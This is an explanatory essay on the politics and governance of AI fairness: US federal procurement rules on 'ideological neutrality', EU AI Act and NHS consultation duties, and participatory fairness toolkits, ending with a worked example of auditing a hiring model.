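A separate order, from July 2025, deals with the models themselves. Executive Order 14319, published in the Federal Register's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), allows agencies to buy only large language models that follow two principles:

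- Truth-seeking: the model answers factual questions truthfully, gives priority to historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledges uncertainty.
- Ideological neutrality: the model does not manipulate its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI". Its developer doesn't intentionally build in partisan or ideological judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

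If a vendor breaks these terms and doesn't fix the problem in a reasonable time, the agency can end the contract and charge the vendor for removing the model.

The order defines DEI in AI very broadly. Its definition covers distorting facts about race or sex, manipulating how often each race or sex appears in a model's output, and discrimination, as well as the "incorporation of concepts like critical race theory, transgenderism, unconscious bias, intersectionality, and systemic racism". Nearly everyone would object to distorting facts, but intersectionality is partly a claim about how discrimination works, and American courts and regulators have sometimes accepted it.

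Suppose a federal employee asks a chatbot whether an employer may mistreat Black women as long as it treats white women and Black men fairly. An accurate answer would mention that neither the 1980 court ruling that Crenshaw cites nor the EEOC's 2006 guidance permits this. The order should allow that answer, since it is true and the user asked. But a cautious vendor might prefer a model that avoids the subject. The Congressional Black Caucus Foundation's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) warns that the order may suppress references to systemic racism, intersectionality and racial disparities in the tools agencies buy.

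### From the order to contracts

The instructions to agencies have been milder than the order. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), from the White House budget office (OMB), repeats both principles but leaves out the words "such as DEI". Vendors must supply at least an acceptable-use policy, a model card or similar summary, user guides and a way for users to report bad outputs. Agencies can ask for more, including system prompts (the standing instructions a developer gives a model) and the results of bias tests. They had until 11 March 2026 to change their procurement rules. The guidance expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

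The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges contracts for much of the government, needed three attempts to write a clause on AI data safeguarding. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026), in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, report that the March draft named DEI as a dogma, and that the June draft dropped the reference but tightened the vendor's duty. Companies still objected, according to Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*. A trade coalition said that contractors who supply other firms' models can't guarantee neutrality, and the software company Palantir wanted GSA to withdraw the rule.

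The final version of the clause mostly drops the phrase "unbiased AI principles". A vendor now has to make "reasonable efforts" to build a model that prioritises accuracy and objectivity (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). The government can run its own tests for bias, truthfulness and "unsolicited ideological content", and can suspend the model at any time. If the government ends a contract for cause, the vendor's bill for removal can't exceed 25 per cent of the order. The clause took effect on 19 October 2026, with formal rulemaking to follow, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. It doesn't apply to AI that contractors use only internally.

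Critics of the earlier drafts were relieved but still had reservations. In *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026), the procurement scholar Jessica Tillipman said the changes reflected how unworkable the original requirement was. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supported testing for bias but didn't know what "unsolicited ideological content" meant. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought officials could still use the wording to put political pressure on a vendor, though less easily than before.

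The Pentagon followed on 20 October with a memo that calls compliance mandatory. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that the memo comes with template contract language, which each branch can adapt to the risks of what it is buying.

Enforcement has been weak, according to Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy. Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, points out that vendors assess themselves, user complaints go to the vendor, and agencies need to change existing contracts only where "practicable". Her organisation and others had complained to OMB that xAI's model Grok was neither objective nor neutral, citing its statements about "white genocide" in South Africa and its apparent doubts about the Holocaust death toll. By March 2026 the government had not acted on the complaint and was expanding its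 use of Grok. Hickok is a party to that complaint, but a neutrality rule loses credibility if officials don't apply it to a model with the opposite political bias from the one they object to.

### Can a model be neutral?

Supporters of the order have a good example in Google's Gemini, which in early 2024 produced pictures of Vikings, popes and American founders of the wrong race or sex. Google paused the feature and admitted that its attempt to show a range of people did not allow for cases where a range was plainly wrong. A government that serves people of every political view has good reason not to buy a model that distorts history, or one that praises some races and refuses to praise others.

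D'Ignazio and Klein could agree that Gemini's images of Vikings were a mistake. *Data Feminism* holds that data are never neutral, because people decide what to count and which categories to use, but it also places great emphasis on accuracy. Applying its principle of considering context would have caught the mistake, since a setting that makes sense for "a doctor" makes no sense for "a tenth-century Viking".

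The order forbids developers to build in judgements intentionally, as though a model without such interference would be neutral. Hickok argues instead that bias is inherent in the data and design of every AI system, because a model amplifies the most common views in its training text. Amazon's recruitment tool marked down women's CVs though nobody intended it to, so the neutrality principle would hardly have applied. A developer who corrected such a fault might even worry that the correction would count as "manipulating" representation.

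Suppose 40 per cent of a country's doctors are women, but only 10 per cent of the doctors in a model's pictures are women. Raising the figure to 40 per cent makes the model more accurate, so the truth-seeking principle supports it. A developer who raises it to 50 per cent needs some other justification, such as encouraging girls to apply to medical school. Not all users will share that aim, so it seems fair to expect the developer to disclose it.

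Vendors can meet the transparency part of the order's neutrality principle by disclosing the system prompt, specifications or evaluations. This closely resembles the feminist practice of stating one's position instead of claiming to have none. But the order treats value judgements as additions to be declared, whereas Haraway would say that undeclared ones remain even after disclosure.

Questions about causes are harder to handle than requests for pictures. If someone asks why Black women in the United States die of pregnancy-related causes so much more often than white women, a model that gives only the death rates hasn't answered the question. A model that says only "racism" has the same fault as the "Racism in Jail" chart title. The best answer would set out the main explanations and the evidence for each, including the evidence on discrimination. It would satisfy the truth-seeking principle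 and most of what *Data Feminism* recommends, although a vendor can't be sure that officials would regard it as neutral. "Data are never neutral" is a good argument against treating a model's default output as fair, but it doesn't imply that every output is equally slanted or that a developer may pick whichever slant it likes.

### Research funding

Federal money for work on inequality has also shrunk. In 2024 Republican staff on a US Senate committee listed 3,483 grants from the National Science Foundation (NSF), worth over $2 billion, that they said promoted DEI or similar ideas. The staff relied heavily on keywords. ProPublica found that the list included a study of how mint plants evolve, apparently because its description used words such as "diversify" and "female".

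In April 2025 the NSF began cancelling grants that it said no longer fitted its priorities, such as those on diversity and misinformation. By summer it had cancelled more than 1,500, originally worth over $1 billion. Courts restored some of the money, including grants to University of California researchers. But in August 2025 the Supreme Court let the National Institutes of Health go ahead with about $783 million of similar cuts to medical research.

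These totals cover every field, and science education suffered especially badly, so they don't show how much research on AI and inequality has lost. Losing even a few grants could matter, because projects such as the feminicide alerts, which the NSF helped to fund, have no customers whose money could replace them.

The government also changed what it asks researchers to study. In early 2025 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes widely used technical guidance, removed "AI fairness" from the work it asked of its AI Safety Institute's partners and added reducing "ideological bias". That July the administration's AI Action Plan called for NIST to delete references to DEI from its framework for managing AI risks. Responsible-AI staff who had cited that framework to justify a subgroup test would then need another argument.

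### What the EU AI Act asks for

Most of the duties in the EU's 2024 AI Act concern "high-risk" systems, such as those for hiring, credit and public benefits. Article 27 requires some organisations to assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before using it. These are mainly public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. The assessment must set out the groups likely to be affected, the risks to them, and what the organisation will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain.

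The Act doesn't require anyone to ask those groups what they think. Its main provisions on affected people are:

| Situation | What the Act provides |
|---|---|
| A company develops a high-risk system | It must consider the risks to children and other vulnerable groups |
| An employer introduces one at work | It must first inform the workers affected and their representatives |
| An organisation assesses the effect on rights | A recital, which isn't binding, says it could involve representatives of affected groups where appropriate |
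| A system helps to make a decision about someone | The organisation must tell the person, who can ask for an explanation if the effects are serious |
| A company adopts a voluntary code of conduct | The Act encourages diverse teams and participation by affected groups |

The binding parts reach only the third rung of Arnstein's ladder, informing. The European Parliament's 2023 version would have required organisations to involve representatives of affected groups in the assessment as far as possible, and to give bodies such as equality regulators six weeks to respond. The final law omitted this. The older GDPR requires organisations to seek people's views on high-risk data processing, but only "where appropriate".

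Even the weaker duties have been delayed. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but amendments that the Commission proposed in November 2025 and the EU adopted in 2026 moved the date to December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. The rights assessments are delayed too, so no organisation has yet had to carry one out under the Act.

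Companies can voluntarily do more than the EU AI Act requires. In *The EU AI Act in Development Practice*, Hollanek, Pi and colleagues (2025) offer a compliance toolkit based partly on feminist theory and design justice. They observe that the Act assumes an AI system will be built, whereas a team using their toolkit first has to justify using AI at all. (They describe the rights assessment as a duty of the system's producer, but Article 27 assigns it to certain organisations that use such a system.) A company that wants only to comply can skip justifying its use of AI, and Hollanek and colleagues acknowledge that practitioners seldom use such toolkits.

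### A duty to involve patients in England

Since 2003, National Health Service (NHS) bodies in England have had a legal duty to involve or consult patients when they plan services or consider changing them, and patients can sue if they fail to do so. In 2006 a Derbyshire patient, Pam Smith, challenged a local trust that had chosen a large private company to run a GP practice without consulting its patients. The first judge thought consultation would have made no difference. The Court of Appeal overturned the decision, ruling that the trust would have had to show that its choice would "inevitably" have been the same.

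That is a stronger position than any participant had in Anthropic's or OpenAI's consultations. It made skipping consultation risky, and NHS bodies now routinely consult on large changes such as hospital closures.

It's much less clear that the duty changed what they decided. A parliamentary committee heard in 2007 that trusts often seemed to have made up their minds before they consulted. A 2012 review of 28 studies of patient involvement in the NHS, by Carole Mockford and colleagues, found a range of effects on services, but the evidence was poor and there was very little on cost. Parliament also loosened the duty in 2007. NHS bodies can now involve people by consulting them, giving them information "or in other ways", so a leaflet may sometimes be enough.

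The duty to involve patients applies to AI only indirectly. If an English maternity unit wanted software that listens to appointments, patients could argue that it changes how they receive care, so the hospital must involve them. They could not make the hospital refuse the software, and the developer of the underlying model would have no such duty to them.

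## Can the critiques be turned into ordinary development steps?

Where the law doesn't require a company to consult anyone, staff who want to consult people anyway need a method that fits the way they already work. Mary Lockwood, an independent researcher in Britain, argues in *Equity Bias* (2026) that neither Data Feminism nor Design Justice has supplied one. She values both critiques but thinks they have had little practical influence because they lack "concrete methodologies that can operate within existing institutional frameworks while maintaining critical commitments".

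The first part of this charge is easy to answer, because methods do exist. In an afternoon, a team could draw the Design Justice Network's Venn diagrams of who takes part, who benefits and who loses. It's much harder to find a method that companies will accept and that still addresses power.

### What the tools ask people to do

Lockwood's own framework treats bias as a sign of whose knowledge a system contains. Developers should therefore bring in more points of view instead of trying to make the system neutral. They repeat three stages for as long as the system runs:

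1. **Equity Archaeology.** Developers work out whose assumptions shaped the data and the goals, and list everyone the system affects. For a pain-management tool, they might find that most of the data came from men.
2. **Co-Creating Meaning.** Affected people help to define the problem and what would count as success. Survivors of domestic abuse, for example, could warn a team that its tool wrongly assumes everyone can safely call the police.
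3. **Ongoing Accountability.** The organisation keeps checking the system with regular input from the community. Lockwood suggests that a standing community board could have the power to trigger a redesign.

Lockwood's framework has few instructions. She doesn't say who in a company would carry out the archaeology or who would appoint the board. She leaves practical tools for the first two stages to future research, so her charge applies to her own framework too.

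HEAT, the EU compliance toolkit from Hollanek and colleagues, is much more specific. It's a free web application aimed mainly at product managers, who can assign its tasks to colleagues. A team first defines its problem, lists existing ways of dealing with it and looks up past failures of similar AI. The team then assesses possible harms, and HEAT advises doing this with marginalized groups and paying them. Later tasks cover the interface, the data and the model. The company should also appoint an officer to oversee complaints. Most tasks include a form, and the application turns the answers into a document the company can show auditors.

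Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025), in *Co-Producing AI*, draw on Design Justice for a lifecycle in which citizens, specialists and engineers make decisions together. It has five phases:

1. In co-framing, they agree on the problem, the main risks and a plan for participation.
2. In co-design, they choose the data, the type of model and the interface.
3. In co-implementation, engineers train the model, while citizens review summaries of the data and reports of its errors.
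4. In co-deployment, citizens' representatives test the system alongside specialists, and a charter sets out who is responsible for any harm.
5. In co-maintenance, the partners audit the system regularly, and a citizens' assembly or standing committee can recommend changing, suspending or retiring it.

*AI Fairness Checklist*, by Madaio and colleagues at Microsoft Research, presents the tool closest to ordinary corporate practice. The checklist has six stages (envision, define, prototype, build, launch and evolve), each linked to meetings that teams already hold, such as code reviews. Teams have to customise it for their own product.

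The checklist includes some of the same questions as the two books. In the first stage, the team considers whether the system should exist, who will gain or lose power, and whether any affected group would prefer not to have it. The checklist also covers intersecting groups. If the team can't fix a problem during development, it should record why and "consider aborting development".

### Who can stop a project?

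None of the four tools gives people outside the company a clear and tested way to stop a project:

| Tool | Who does the work | What outsiders can do | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equity Bias | Developers, with affected people | Perhaps trigger a redesign through a board | Proposed only |
| HEAT | Product managers and their teams | Give views and complain | Released and in use |
| Co-Producing AI | Citizens, specialists and engineers | Veto in principle, but the phases mention only recommendations | Proposed only |
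| Fairness checklist | Product teams | Give views and complain | In use in some organisations |

Mushkani and colleagues say they built community veto rights into the lifecycle. But in describing its five phases, they don't say who would cast the veto or when, and the committee in the last phase can only make recommendations. They also acknowledge that they haven't examined how a veto would work alongside an organisation's lines of accountability.

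Lockwood says that inclusion "does not mean redistributing full decision-making power". She points out that patients shouldn't decide which operations other patients have. But a patient can refuse her own operation, whereas a jobseeker usually can't refuse to be ranked by an employer's software.

HEAT gives teams "exit doors", which are real examples of companies deciding against AI. One company chose not to build a recommendation engine for a gambling product. Teams read in the toolkit that affected people have a legitimate right to reject an AI system, but the company decides whether to respect that right. Similarly, a team using the fairness checklist takes its most serious concerns to the company's own leaders.

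Community groups can refuse to take part, which is one power that no company has to grant them. *Community Partnerships Playbook* (Cutler, Kleinman and colleagues, 2024) encourages them to use it. Staff at the University of Michigan wrote the playbook with three community organisations in the state, and HEAT recommends it to its users. It lists questions for both sides to settle before they start, such as who will benefit, how much time the work will take, who gets paid and how everyone will know when the project is over.

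One of the three organisations, Detroit Disability Power, won't promote a study to its members if it pays less than $50. Erin Keith of the Detroit Justice Center, another of the three, says of choosing partners, "If it's not a hell yes, it's a no." Refusing protects an organisation's time and reputation, but the company can proceed without that organisation or look for a partner that asks for less.

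### Have the tools changed anything?

There is more evidence about the design of these tools than about their results. *A Toolkit for Compliance, a Toolkit for Justice* (Hollanek, Vignali and colleagues, 2025) describes how British academics and an Italian AI company developed HEAT over about 18 months. An advisory board of 23 experts made 177 comments on a draft. The researchers then tried out the toolkit with 74 people in three sessions: three executives from a small AI firm, 17 staff from a telecoms company and 54 practitioners taking a master's course.

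The participants found HEAT easy to navigate. Several asked whether finishing every task would make them fully compliant with the law, so the researchers added a section on what to expect. HEAT was already in use when the researchers published, but they don't say how many companies use it. They left testing it on real projects for later, along with research on what people subject to AI decisions need.

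A global consultancy bought the Italian company during the work on HEAT. Such upheaval ends many similar projects, but HEAT survived because it suited the new owner's plans. The consultancy keeps the main version free and pays for updates by selling clients customised private copies. Hollanek and colleagues acknowledge, however, that it could drop the toolkit if it brings no measurable benefit.

Co-Producing AI is still a proposal, based on a review of earlier research and four three-hour workshops in Montréal with a total of 20 people: nine researchers, six people from industry and five civil-society advocates. None took part as ordinary citizens. The participants thought that this kind of cooperation was feasible within normal budgets if everyone's role was clear. One added that monthly meetings would last only if the budget covered childcare and travel for community members, and those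 who would need the childcare might have been less confident that normal budgets were enough.

The Inclusive Design Research Centre's *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI* reports that 48 practitioners helped design the fairness checklist. For *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize* (2024), Madaio, Chen and colleagues later interviewed 13 practitioners from seven organisations about adapting the checklist to their work. Only three had already used it, so most were describing what they would do.

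Most interviewees saw the checklist as a job for product or project managers, and far fewer mentioned involving outside experts. But several thought that going through it as a team would make colleagues more aware of possible harms. One, who had used a similar checklist, said that an early discussion avoided arguments later, because the team could refer back to what it had agreed when someone asked why race or gender was in the model.

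None of this shows that the tools lead to fairer systems. *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools* (Berman, Goyal and Madaio, 2024) reviewed 37 publications that discussed evaluations of 27 tools. Most of the evaluations were small studies of whether people found a tool easy to use, and few considered whether it changed how they developed AI. HEAT's trials fit this pattern, and a team that finds a form easy to fill in may still build the same system it would have built without it.

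Berman and colleagues suggest learning from education, where the US government runs a clearing house that assesses the evidence on teaching methods. A large company could run an experiment by giving a tool to 20 of its 40 product teams, chosen at random, and counting how many teams in each group redesigned or cancelled a product. An experiment this small would detect only a large effect. If six teams with the tool redesigned or cancelled a product and only two without it did, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about one time in four.

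### A hiring model from start to finish

Suppose a large retailer gets 100,000 applications a year for jobs in its call centres. Its recruiters can read only 20,000, so managers want a model to pick which ones. The table combines advice from the four tools and the playbook with the further rights jobseekers would need, and groups the steps by who could make them happen.

| Stage | The product team alone | An executive | A change in law or ownership |
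|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the problem | List alternatives and look up past failures | Decide not to build the model | Give jobseekers a say before the company decides |
| Finding partners | Ask community groups what tends to go wrong | Pay them and agree to share the results | Give them votes that managers can't take away |
| Choosing the data | Check whom the records leave out | Change what counts as a good hire | Give applicants control over how the company uses their records |
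| Testing | Compare results for subgroups | Delay the release to fix a problem | Give independent auditors access |
| Release | Design a complaints process | Pay for staff to handle complaints | Let applicants refuse the model without losing their chance of a job |
| Monitoring | Track results and complaints | Suspend the model | Let an outside body suspend it |

The team first asks whether the retailer needs a model at all. Recruiters might learn more about a candidate from a shorter application form and a ten-minute listening exercise than from a CV. The team can argue for this, but only an executive can cancel the project.

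Next, it looks for partners. The University of Michigan and Detroit Disability Power have worked together on hiring algorithms. The university's researchers knew how bias was likely to arise in the algorithms. Detroit Disability Power knew employment discrimination law, had members who had looked for work as disabled people, and could produce accessible materials. A similar group might tell the retailer that many disabled people have gaps in their work history because of illness.

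This matters because the retailer plans to train its model on past employees who stayed for at least two years. Few of them had gaps in their CVs, partly because recruiters seldom hired people who did. The records can't show how well the rejected applicants would have done. Lockwood gives a similar example, in which a model trained on hiring data from elite firms shuts out career changers, self-taught programmers and people with employment gaps. The team can find this problem by itself but needs the head of recruitment to agree to a different definition of a good hire.

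The team then tests the model on past applications, using disability information that some applicants volunteered. The model shortlists 20 per cent of applicants overall. The rate is only slightly lower, at about 18 per cent, both for disabled people and for people over 50. But the model shortlists only 44 of the 400 disabled applicants over 50, or 11 per cent. The margin of error is about 3 points, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. If 2,000 people in this group apply each year, recruiters will read 180 fewer of their applications than they would at the overall rate.

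Suppose that telling the model to ignore employment gaps raises the group's rate to 17 per cent, but retraining and retesting it would delay the release by a month. Someone then has to decide whether to wait. Madaio and colleagues' interviewees often didn't know who had the authority to make such decisions. One wanted an adviser with enough expertise and seniority to approve the work or question whether it should go ahead. The retailer should name such an adviser at the start, before anyone knows how much a delay will cost.

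After the release, the team tracks the shortlisting rates every month. It should also ask its partners about people who have stopped applying, because the figures no longer include those people. If 1,000 rejected applicants a year ask for a person to read their application, and each reading takes 15 minutes, the retailer needs 250 hours of recruiters' time. The team can design the request form in a day, but it is useless unless an executive funds those hours.

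The team can therefore find out a great deal, but it has little authority to make decisions. An executive could go further and sign a contract that lets an outside panel suspend the model. The contract would bind the retailer until it expired, but a later executive could decline to renew it. Jobseekers would need a legal right or a share in the ownership to keep that power if the company wanted to end it.

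### Adoption or shared control

A company can adopt a checklist without changing who is in charge, and may never discuss whether that should change. Critics who demand shared control keep that issue under discussion, but few companies agree to the demand.

The fairness checklist does ask about power, but teams have trouble answering. One of Madaio and colleagues' interviewees loved the question about who gains and loses power, but expected colleagues to reply, "Well, what do I do about that?" Teams have to turn each question into a task, give it to someone and set a deadline. That is hard to do with thinking about power because, unlike with measuring error rates, teams can't tell when they have finished. Another interviewee feared that people would treat a compulsory checklist as "busywork".

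HEAT's designers tried to discourage box-ticking by showing progress with colours instead of tick marks. But the material on justice is still optional, and companies can edit their own copies and remove sections they consider irrelevant.

Some people would accept this and adopt whatever a company will agree to. At the retailer, raising the rate from 11 to 17 per cent would mean recruiters read 120 more applications a year from disabled people over 50. Those applicants would benefit even if the company's ownership never changed. Colleagues may also become more alert to harm, and they can cite a written record when they object to a release. But this depends on goodwill. An interviewee who had used an ethics checklist called it useful for people who discuss the issues in good faith, but didn't know how to get companies to do that.

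The other answer is to insist on shared control from the start, as Costanza-Chock's arguments for community ownership suggest. Otherwise the company can take credit for consulting people and drop the repair when managers lose interest. But if jobseekers' groups would accept nothing less than a full veto, the retailer would probably refuse, and the groups might get neither a veto nor a subgroup test.

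A company can share control over one decision at a time, so the choice is less stark than it seems. The retailer could agree that a panel of jobseekers' organisations may suspend the model whenever it shortlists a large subgroup at less than four-fifths of the overall rate. The original model would fail at 55 per cent of the overall rate (11 against 20), and the repaired one would pass at 85 per cent. Such an agreement would also answer the question about what to do, because someone has to write the clause, choose the panel and get an executive's signature.

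Executives might accept such a clause because they could predict when the panel would use it. But it would not protect groups too small to measure, and a panel that objected to letting software rank people at all would have no power over a model that passed. None of the studies of these tools describes a company that has signed anything similar. Community organisations could make the clause a condition of taking part, as the playbook's advice to be selective would allow. They would have much more leverage with a company that needed their help than with a retailer that already gets 100,000 applications a year.
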